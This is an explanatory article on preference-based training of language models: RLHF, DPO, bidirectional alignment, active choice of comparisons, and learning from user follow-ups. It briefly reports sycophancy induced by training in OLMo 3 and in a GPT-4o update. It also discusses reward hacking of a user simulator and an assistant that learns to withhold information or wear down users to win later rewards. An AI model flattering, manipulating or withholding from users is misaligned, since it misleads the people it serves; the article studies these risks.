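# Learning Human Preferences from Interaction: Algorithms for Bidirectional Alignment

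## What bidirectional alignment asks for and how preference training usually works

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. For chatbots and coding assistants, much of that work happens before release, when people compare pairs of responses and developers train the model to produce the kind those people chose. Bidirectional alignment is a broader framework in which AI adapts to people, and people get help to understand, critique, work with and adapt to AI. The idea has drawn researchers from machine learning and from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers.

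*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why bidirectional alignment is useful with the case of a developer who at first relies on an AI coding assistant's suggestions to work quickly. After some suggestions turn out to be wrong, the developer checks results more carefully and prefers suggestions that come with an explanation. Then the assistant gets things right for a while, and the developer relies on it more again and checks less.

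If asked to choose between a bare block of code and the same code with its reasoning explained, this developer would probably have given different answers at different stages, none of them mistaken. The assistant's own errors caused part of this change. So the preference that training aims at changes during use, partly because of how the assistant behaves.

### Preference training, step by step

The usual method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues adapted it in 2022 to make language models follow instructions. RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example responses. This model serves as the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x.

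The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Thousands of these choices make up the training data, which is then turned into scores.

For that, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a person prefers one response to the other:

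P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Say response A has a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator picks A. With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

Nobody can observe these scores, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate them. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A in the example, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, it is 1.31, and training adjusts the two scores much more strongly, pushing them towards each other.

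The annotators are not involved after this point. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient update raises the probability of responses that scored better than average and lowers the probability of the rest. The update follows the average of (r − b) × ∇ log π(y|x), where r is the score of response y to prompt x, b is a baseline such as the mean score, π is the policy, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make y more likely. This average is over responses the current policy would write, so the basic method needs on-policy data, meaning responses from the same version of the model that is being trained.

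A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases its score without limit will find text that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this distance.

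The earlier scores illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a model can give only response A or response B, π₀ gives each half the time, and β is 1. A policy that matches π₀ has an average score of 1.5 and no penalty. Always giving A raises the average score to 2.0 but adds a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 1.31. The best policy gives A 73% of the time, with an average score of 1.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a net of 1.62. If β is 0.1, the penalty for the same departure from π₀ is a tenth as large, and the best policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

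Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β). Anyone can run that equation backwards and recover the score from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

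The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the example, log(0.73/0.5) − log(0.27/0.5) is 1.0, the original gap between A and B. DPO replaces the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with this expression and trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses. This removes the separate reward model and the stage that optimises a policy against it, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains.

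A drawback of basic DPO is that it learns from a stored file of comparison pairs, which an older or different model may have written. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise allows the pairs used in RLHF to come from a model other than the reference model π₀. This mismatch between models matters a good deal for learning from live use, because people react to whichever version they are using.

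### Three assumptions behind the method

All these formulas use a single r that doesn't depend on time or on what the person has seen before, so they assume fixed preferences. Shankar and colleagues found that people's standards changed as they interacted with a model's outputs, even in the narrow task of judging those outputs. They named this effect criteria drift, and *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) discusses it alongside bidirectional alignment. Criteria drift is a particular problem for preference training because an annotator's job is to look at outputs and judge them.

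Standard RLHF also scores single responses. An annotator who sees only one exchange may rate a clarifying question below a confident guess, because they can't see that the question would have saved an hour of work later.

Preference training also relies on annotators to stand in for users, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labelers among the main limitations of the method of Ouyang and colleagues. A broader pool would only partly help, because the basic method still fits one score for everybody. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of short answers. If β is 0.1 and the starting policy gives short and long answers equally often, the best policy gives short answers 98% of the time, even when the annotators make no errors.

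Some recent preference data involves no human judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3, a family of open models whose DPO stage included 125,000 pairs of responses written by two other models. In each pair, the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. After the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 showed more than twice the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training only on the pairs from the two models produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

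### Alignment in two directions

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) gave bidirectional alignment its current meaning in *Position*, a paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that had circulated as a preprint since 2024. A robot study had used a similar phrase in 2022. One direction of their framework, aligning AI to humans, is what most engineers mean by alignment, and it covers finding out which values people hold and training, steering and customising AI to fit them. The other, aligning humans to AI, covers how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI systems, and how individuals and societies change their behaviour in response.

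Shen and colleagues use "aligning humans to AI" to cover critical thinking, auditing deployed systems and adjusting trust, so it includes learning when to refuse an AI system's advice. The developer would learn which kinds of code the assistant tends to get wrong, and would check its work based on its actual error rate rather than the memory of a recent bad week. The assistant, in turn, would detect the developer's new caution and start explaining its output.

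The framework rests on a literature review. Shen and colleagues searched for work from January 2019 to January 2024 and narrowed the 34,213 results to 411 publications. A team of 13 researchers from several disciplines then sorted these by the kind of question they addressed. Most of the work on specifying values used explicit feedback, such as ratings, rankings or written principles. Implicit feedback, which comes from ordinary behaviour such as rephrasing a request or discarding a suggestion, was underexplored, as was adapting a system interactively while somebody uses it. On the human side, many studies tried to explain particular AI decisions, but few tried to teach people the general skills needed to use and criticise AI.

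The review also found a split between disciplines. Machine learning researchers turned ratings and rankings into training data. Researchers in human-computer interaction recorded a much wider range of signals, including sketches and gestures, but mostly used them to understand people. As a result, a lot of evidence about what users want was not used to train models. The count is almost three years old and describes where researchers had put their effort, so it isn't evidence that implicit feedback works.

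### A reward for the whole interaction

Shen and colleagues describe the goal in words. Chen and colleagues, who built their paper around a September 2025 workshop with 70 participants, write down an objective. Standard training, leaving the KL penalty aside, looks for the policy that maximises

the average of r(x, y)

where y is one response to one prompt. Their alternative scores a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions as a person and an AI system work together:

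the average of Σₜ r(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; everything before step t)

Here xₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ is what the human does and aₜ is what the AI does. The developer's actions include writing prompts, checking outputs and editing code, and the assistant's include producing code and expressing doubt. The reward at each step can depend on both actions and on the whole history, so the same block of code can receive a different reward depending on whether the developer is in a trusting or a wary phase. The standard objective of preference training is the special case in which the interaction has a single step and the human's action is left out.

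The two objectives can favour different responses, as an example with invented numbers shows. The assistant can hand over code with full confidence, which the developer rates at 1.0, or hand over the same code and flag one function as doubtful, which the developer rates at 0.7. After the confident version, the developer merges the code unread, and a bug later subtracts 2.0. After the flagged version, the developer checks the function and fixes it, which adds 0.5. Training on single responses favours the confident version, but over the trajectory the flagged version totals 1.2 and the confident one −1.0. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that an action people prefer in the moment can lead to overreliance, while a clarifying question or an admission of uncertainty can improve the work that follows.

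They also define complementarity, which holds when a person and an AI acting together earn a higher reward than either would alone. This is a demanding standard, since studies they cite found that human-AI teams failed to beat the better of the two working alone unless someone had deliberately structured the collaboration.

This objective fits the developer's case far better than the standard one, but it comes with almost no instructions for putting it into practice, and Chen and colleagues are open about much of what is missing. They run no experiment and offer no way to estimate r. Participants at the workshop reported a lack of standard metrics, good interaction data and studies that follow people over time. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of data, and data from real people is expensive. A more uncomfortable problem is that a system rewarded for what users do later has an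 incentive to influence their behavior. Chen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to withhold information in the name of better long-run performance.

### Is the framework too broad to test?

Bidirectional alignment covers training methods, user interfaces, education and social change, so it is open to the objection that nothing could count against it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a general form of this objection to all alignment research, arguing that the goal is not well defined because it presumes a set of human values stable enough to identify. Bidirectional alignment seems more vulnerable to this objection than ordinary alignment because it assumes that values will change. If the AI and the person adapt to each other, they may end up in agreement because the assistant learned something or because it wore the person down,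 and agreement alone doesn't show which happened.

*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal from proponents of the framework, still lists how to measure bidirectional alignment, technically and socially, among its open research questions.

The best reply so far comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They broke the broad idea into eight narrow properties and examined which ones existing benchmarks measure. Two of the eight come from the framework of Shen and colleagues: whether a system keeps track of what a user has said over many turns, and whether it adapts to that user. Another, verification support, comes from separate work by Terry and colleagues and means helping users check an output. Two trained coders from outside the author team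 scored 16 benchmarks on each property, with 0 for absent, 1 for partial and 2 for explicitly measured. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether users get help checking a model's output. Of the 11 in the main set, only one measured users' control over how a model reaches its answer, and it did so only partly.

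So people can score parts of the framework consistently, which answers the strongest form of the complaint, but not all of it. The audit rated what benchmarks measure, and a benchmark for memory over many turns gives little evidence of whether a user's values changed for good reasons. Both properties taken from Shen and colleagues concern the AI adapting to the person, so the audit had to use other sources for the human side.

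A second experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues addresses the objection, also discussed by Chen and colleagues, that these problems may come from workflow design and that better interfaces would solve them without any change to training. The objection is partly right. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two clinical assistants built on one model with identical weights. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The difference comes entirely from the software around the model. But in the experiment, which covered 180 transcripts across four set-ups, three frontier models received the same instructions to help users verify answers. One model rose to the top of the scale for verification support, and another did not change. Good design around a model therefore helps only if the model responds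 to it, which depends on training.

### Four tests for a candidate method

The bidirectional alignment framework doesn't prescribe an algorithm. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a workshop announcement, lists reinforcement learning, interactive learning and multi-task learning as techniques that could drive it, but these categories are broad enough to exclude very few methods. Many relevant methods were developed for other purposes, so calling one a candidate implementation of bidirectional alignment is a judgement about how well it fits the framework. Assistance games, for example, are a formal model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

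*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) comes closest to an algorithm built for bidirectional alignment. It trains two policies together, one for the AI and one for the human, and applies a KL penalty to each once it drifts too far from where it began. In the test, an AI that saw only a 3-by-3 patch of an 8-by-8 grid had to reach a goal using messages from a partner that saw the whole map. It succeeded in 85.5% of attempts, against 70.3% when only the AI adapted. However, the "human" was a neural network, and an engineer cannot set a drift limit for a person or update a person's weights. The comparison system also lacked several other components, including the one that offered the partner guidance, so the 15-point gap does not isolate the benefit of mutual adaptation.

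Four questions make the judgement less arbitrary. They are an interpretation of the framework, and Shen and colleagues do not present them as tests.

1. **Does the method learn from people during use?** The people should be actual users, and what they do after release should change how the system behaves.
2. **Does it follow preferences as they change?** The developer's wary phase should count for less once it is over, so the method has to discard old evidence as well as take in new.
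3. **Does it help people understand and correct the system?** This is the human half of the framework, and a method can do very well on the other questions while ignoring it.
4. **Is it affordable for very many users?** Computing cost matters here, and so does the time and attention the method takes from each person. This question owes the most to practice and the least to the framework's text, though the same workshop did ask for scalable methods.

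Standard RLHF does badly on the first question because annotators finish labelling before users start using the model. New rounds of labelling can track changing preferences, but only slowly, and the preferences are still the annotators'. The training objective also doesn't account for what users understand. Few methods cost less, though, because one training run produces one model for everyone, and more users don't add to the cost of labelling. That cost depends on how many comparisons annotators must make, and some comparisons improve a reward model far more than others.

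## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

Collecting human choices is the slow and expensive part of preference training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, reports that one comparison costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. A team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that pace, 200,000 comparisons take 67 to 100 weeks, and 20,000 take 7 to 10.

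A language model can make the comparisons for much less money than people can. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 on helpfulness tasks and a synthetic one about $0.01. At every matched budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. But synthetic data stopped helping after the first few hundred dollars, while human data kept improving the models. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than their best result with synthetic data, though none did on summarization.

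Human labels are not always worth their price. But a judge model can supply only the preferences it has already learned, so it is a poor source of information about a developer's current preferences. Learning those requires asking the developer, and the number of questions matters.

### From search engines to language models

Research on learning from few comparisons predates chatbots. In 2009, Yue and Joachims's *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* studied search engines that learn from their users' behaviour. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull earns money and gives information. In the dueling version, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* applies this to cases such as the taste of food, where people can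 easily compare options but have no natural scale for scoring them. Researchers measure success by regret, the total reward lost compared with making the best choice every time.

RLHF included a version of this idea from the start. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse. They would have preferred to choose each query by its value of information (the expected improvement from learning the answer) but left that to later work.

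Offline RLHF collects all its labels before training the policy, so every comparison is between responses from the starting model. As the policy improves, it produces responses unlike any that people judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Online RLHF gathers new comparisons during training from the current policy's responses, so people judge the mistakes that policy makes.

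### Four ways to spend the same labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares four algorithms that differ in when they train and which pairs of responses they show. Each algorithm started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and drew on 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. Every prompt led to one choice between two responses.

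| Variant | Source of the responses | Timing of training | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all choices are in | Two random samples |
| Periodic | Model from the last retraining | From scratch after every 400 batches | Two random samples |
| Online | Current model | After every batch | Two at random from 16 samples |
| Information-directed | Current model | After every batch | The pair among 16 samples with the most uncertain outcome |

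Periodic training uses each policy for 25,600 choices before replacing it. A shorter period works better, but each retraining starts again on all the data collected so far, so retraining more often takes more computation. The online variant avoids this by adjusting the existing reward model and policy slightly after each batch.

Both variants that update after every batch keep a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from choices, as DPO does, but could not make it competitive. One advantage of a reward model is that it can score pairs nobody has judged. In each round of the online variant, people or their stand-ins make 64 choices. The policy then learns from 512 signals, about three-quarters of which come from pairs without a human label. Most of these pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.

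### The update rule and the nudge

For a response y and a rival y′, the policy update is

(p − ½ + ε) × ∇ log π(y|x) − β × ∇ KL(π̄ ‖ π)

Here p is the reward model's probability that a person would choose y over y′. The second term, computed token by token, keeps the policy near an anchor, π̄. This anchor is a moving average of the policy's recent weights, whereas standard RLHF keeps the policy close to the fixed starting model π₀. The policy can therefore move far from π₀, as long as it does so gradually.

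In the earlier example, response A beats response B 73% of the time. Without ε, the signal is +0.23 for A and −0.23 for B. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so the two signals cancel. Adding the small positive number ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, keeps them from cancelling completely. If ε were 0.01, the signals would be +0.24 and −0.22.

This tiny nudge made a large difference. Earlier online methods improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. Engineers could go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both gave worse final performance than the nudge.

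Asghari and colleagues show the collapse but don't explain it. One plausible cause is that lowering the probability of a bad response doesn't determine where that probability goes. Some of it can move to text that the model never samples during training, so the reward model can't correct it. The nudge may counteract this by giving every pair a small net push towards text the model did produce. This explanation is a guess, which one could test by tracking how much probability is on unsampled text as a run without the nudge begins to fail.

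### Finding the pair worth asking about

A single reward model gives one probability for each pair, and 50% can mean either that people are evenly split or that the model is uncertain. The information-directed variant separates these cases with an ensemble, a set of slightly different reward models whose disagreement measures that uncertainty.

Training 100 full reward models would take far too much compute, so Asghari and colleagues attach 100 heads to one shared language model. Each head is a pair of small networks whose outputs are added together. One network keeps its random starting weights, and the other learns from people's choices. Where there is plenty of data, the trained networks learn to compensate for the random ones and the heads agree, but where there is little data, the random differences remain. The heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

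Suppose there are only three heads, and each gives the probability that a developer prefers response A to response B. In the first pair, the responses are the same code with different variable names, and all three heads give 0.5. In the second, A explains its code and B doesn't, and the heads give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.107 for the second.

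If the developer picks A both times, we can weight each of the three heads in proportion to the probability it gave that choice. In the first pair, all three heads gave A the same probability, so the weights stay equal and the prediction stays at 50%. In the second pair, the weights move from a third each to 7%, 33% and 60%, and the prediction for A rises to 71%. If the developer had picked B, it would have dropped to 29%. Only the second comparison is informative, whichever option the developer picks. The real algorithm trains every head on each choice instead of reweighting them, so the variance is only a proxy for this information gain.

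The current policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the algorithm computes 100 choice probabilities, one per head, and it shows people the pair whose probabilities have the largest variance. Using probabilities instead of scores helps avoid asking about pairs where the heads disagree only about the size of the gap between two responses. If one head puts the gap at 5 and another puts it at 8, they predict the same choice with 99.3% and 99.97% confidence.

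In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

### A tenfold gain, from simulated choices

The information-directed variant needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Earlier work on active exploration had reported gains of two to five times. At $1.30 a choice, the saving would be about $234,000.

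All of these choices, however, came from a user simulator, not people. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and drew a choice at random from that probability. Its preferences are hard to copy because it is much larger than the Gemma model. But the noise in its choices follows exactly the formula that the reward model being trained assumes, and it doesn't tire or change its standards, even over a hundred thousand pairs.

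The same simulator supplied the final win rates on 1,000 held-out prompts, so a policy that learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator would raise its win rate. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm learns a fixed, complicated preference from few choices, but weaker evidence that people would like the result.

The comparison with offline RLHF also combines several changes: training after every batch, the nudge, the extra training pairs and the active choice of queries. Even with randomly chosen pairs, the online variant did much better than the offline one, so the ensemble accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. The paper deliberately leaves out details that an outside team would need to reproduce the result.

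The most quoted number from this work, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each algorithm's win rate, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. They then extended both curves until their algorithm's win rate with a million choices matched that of offline RLHF with a billion. A million is 5 times the number of prompts they had, and a billion is 5,000 times that number.

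Small errors grow quickly in an extrapolation this long. The headline figures imply that the number of offline labels needed rises roughly as the number of online labels to the power of 2.2. If the true power were 1.9, the gain at a million choices would still be very large, at about 340-fold. Nobody has run either experiment.

### Should the system ask about close calls?

Researchers disagree about which pairs are informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, because the preference is most ambiguous there. But *S-EPOA* (2024), which uses preference learning to train agents in control tasks, proves under simplifying assumptions that ensemble disagreement tends to select behaviours with similar total reward. People often can't tell such behaviours apart and, unlike a simulator, may get bored and answer carelessly.

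The largest comparison of selection rules suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor basis for choosing pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses with 30 language models, used different rules to choose the pairs, and had another language model judge them. After DPO training, random pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.046, while pairs with maximum uncertainty raised it by only 0.016. Two new rules designed to select pairs with large differences in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. With those two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

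The DeepMind method also picks the most uncertain pair, but its result is compatible with this one if a pair can be useful for training the reward model and still be poor for training the policy. DPO trains the policy on the pairs that the judge labels, and two strong answers with an uncertain winner give it a weak signal. Asghari and colleagues instead use the uncertain pair to improve the reward model, then train the policy largely on pairs with a wide gap in estimated reward. In the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, reward models trained on the most uncertain pairs did about as well as those trained on randomly chosen pairs.

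*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found that actively selected pairs had no consistent advantage over random ones in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection also took about 20 times as long per round. It did help a fragile 2-billion-parameter model, which lost an average of 12 points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs and less than half a point with selected ones, although the random runs varied greatly. The study tested only one method, which picks prompts by the spread of the policy's responses and then picks pairs by their reward gap. Because this method doesn't use an ensemble, the result doesn't test the DeepMind algorithm, but it is a reason for caution about active selection in general.

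### When ordinary sampling explores enough

There is also a mathematical case against elaborate selection. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an algorithm that fits the reward model to all past choices and computes the best KL-penalised policy for that estimate. They call the algorithm greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty. Each comparison pairs a response sampled from this policy with one from the starting model.

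In most bandit problems, a greedy learner can abandon a good option after a few unlucky results and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives every response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the starting model. With β at 1, no response drops below 37% of its original probability, so the learner keeps sampling responses it currently rates poorly and can correct its mistakes.

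Wu and colleagues prove that total regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, whereas older guarantees grow with √T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32. But the new bound also has a factor of e^η, which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) show in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* that the greedy method has a better guarantee than methods with an exploration bonus when the KL penalty is strong, but a worse one as the penalty weakens. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gets a stronger result, in which total regret stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues. But Kang counts only whether the reward model ranks the right response first, and assumes that the best response always beats the others by a clear margin.

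The greedy guarantee is weak when good responses are rare under the starting model. Suppose that model asks a clarifying question once in 1,000 replies, and users would love it. With β at 1, the best KL-penalised policy can ask it at most 2.7 times in 1,000. The greedy method learns this policy efficiently and has almost no regret, but only because the theory measures regret against the same policy. With β at 0.1, the best policy could ask the question most of the time, but the factor of 22,000 then makes the guarantee nearly useless.

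DEPO, short for data-dependent exploration for preference optimization, addresses the case where useful responses are rare. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses. A matrix V accumulates these vectors from past comparisons, and the bonus for a new pair is proportional to

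√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

Suppose responses differ in only two ways, length and tone, and V starts at 1 in each direction. After 99 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in length, V is 100 for length and still 1 for tone. A new pair that differs by one unit in length has a bonus of 0.1, and one that differs by one unit in tone has a bonus of 1. DEPO uses the bonus in an extra term of the DPO objective. This term is meant to keep the policy producing kinds of response that few comparisons have covered.

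DEPO's guarantee assumes the true reward is a linear function of known features, and its regret grows with √T. This rate isn't comparable to Wu and colleagues' log T, because Zhang and colleagues measure DEPO's regret against the best policy under the true reward, while Wu and colleagues use a policy that has to stay near the starting model. Both results assume a fixed reward, which fails if a developer's preferences change.

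The experiments don't settle whether exploration bonuses help. In simulations with six possible actions, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than exploration bonuses. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On new prompts like those in training, DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons with the starting model, against 72.5% for repeated DPO and 73.2% for the best rival exploration method. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, DEPO scored 41.6, repeated DPO 36.1 and the best rival 40.1. Most of DEPO's gain over repeated DPO on this benchmark came from having some exploration bonus. On the other prompts the gain was small, and slightly more than half of it came from the data-dependent version of the bonus.

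The greedy theorem also does not explain the DeepMind result or make its ensemble redundant, because the theorem depends on a penalty tied to a fixed starting model, while Asghari and colleagues tie theirs to an anchor that moves with the policy. With a moving anchor, a neglected response is not guaranteed any particular share of the samples. A developer who keeps the model close to its starting point can reasonably begin with random pairs. Active selection is easier to justify when the model has to move far from that point and each answer is expensive.

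### Someone still has to answer

All of these methods need fewer labels, but people still have to stop and judge. At the speeds in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 20,000 comparisons would take people between 56 and about 1,670 hours. Paid raters can make the comparisons, but they are again standing in for users.

A company can also ask its users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses to the same request and lets the user choose, a feature that Cai and Li (2025) call comparison mode in *Users as Annotators*. Users know their own requests better than any rater, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully, and the company can't insert test questions into their conversations.

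To detect careless users, Cai and Li draw the two responses from models of different strength. If careful users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time, and one who pays attention half the time will choose it 60% of the time. Over many choices, the company can estimate each user's attentiveness and discard labels from careless users. The estimate can easily be wrong, however, because a careful user with unusual taste may also prefer the weaker model fairly often and have their labels discarded.

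If 20,000 questions were spread over a million users, only one user in fifty would get one, which is a small burden for a reward model that everyone shares. Learning what each user wants would require asking each of them questions. A clarifying question can improve the answer at hand, but a comparison makes the user read two answers mostly to improve later versions of the model. The most informative pairs may also be the most tiring to compare, since they tend to differ in substance, and a developer fixing a bug will often skip the choice and type what was wrong.

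## Learning from what users say next in a conversation

A developer's reply of "this crashes on an empty list" contains more information than a click on the better of two answers, and the developer would have written a reply anyway. Much of the public research on such follow-up messages uses WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. The users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs.

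Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages into five types:

| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.51% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Excluding first requests, about 36% of user messages were retries with feedback and under 2% were praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of messages. Praise is rare partly because satisfied users tend to leave, but users who have given up tend to leave too.

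These shares depend heavily on how feedback is defined. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another model to classify 10,000 WildChat follow-ups and found 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Jin and colleagues use a broader category. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how different social classes see it, which could simply be the user's next question rather than feedback.

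Automatic classification also makes many mistakes. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled whole conversations by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini, even with an improved prompt, caught only 36% of the messages with feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 39% contained no feedback.

### What rating buttons miss

Rating buttons seem like a cleaner source of feedback, because people press them on purpose. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a team from eBay and the International Computer Science Institute inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Of these, 32 had a way to give feedback, most often thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The team also had 24 eBay specialists evaluate a selection of feedback tools, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

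A thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong, and users disagree about what it refers to. Even when a feature had produced only one item, some participants thought they were rating that item, while others thought they were rating the whole feature. Some saw the thumbs as a simple vote and looked elsewhere for a way to report a serious problem. Most products didn't explain whether feedback would train the model for everyone or adjust it for one person.

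Frik and colleagues recommend placing visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the output, with a label that names what the user is rating. They suggest following these with a short optional list of problems, a text box, and an explanation of how the company will use the answers. The study didn't measure whether this design produces better training data. Training on thumbs data can also do harm. OpenAI traced an overly flattering GPT-4o update partly to a reward based on this data.

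A follow-up message usually makes clear what it refers to and takes the user no extra effort. But users get even less notice that their messages may become training data than they do when they press a feedback button.

### Two ways to build preference pairs from conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed two methods of what they call reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. The first, user-guided rewrites, uses complaints and corrections. If the developer asks for a function, gets a bare block of code and writes "explain what the loop does", a classifier marks this message as a retry with feedback, and the model rewrites its first answer to address it. The rewrite becomes the preferred response and the first answer the rejected one. Training uses both responses with the original request but leaves out the complaint, so the policy learns to explain the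 loop without being asked.

The second method, user-based rewards, covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 candidate answers, and a reward model scores each one given the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. A language model writes the persona by reading the user's past messages and listing up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond.

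Both methods then apply DPO with the persona p added to every condition. Training maximises

average of log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x, p) / π₀(y⁺|x, p)) − log(π(y⁻|x, p) / π₀(y⁻|x, p)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the gap in brackets. Because of the persona, two users can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders without contradicting each other. Such differences are common. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones.

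Jin and colleagues kept only English-language conversations of at most ten turns, from users with 3 to 100 conversations and some meaningful feedback. They discarded every rewrite that the reward model scored lower than the original answer. They also removed pairs in which the rejected answer was short or scored very badly, and pairs with a large gap in score, because these can be signs of an unclear request.

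These filters still rely on a conventionally trained reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to select which of the users' corrections to use.

### How much the users' words added

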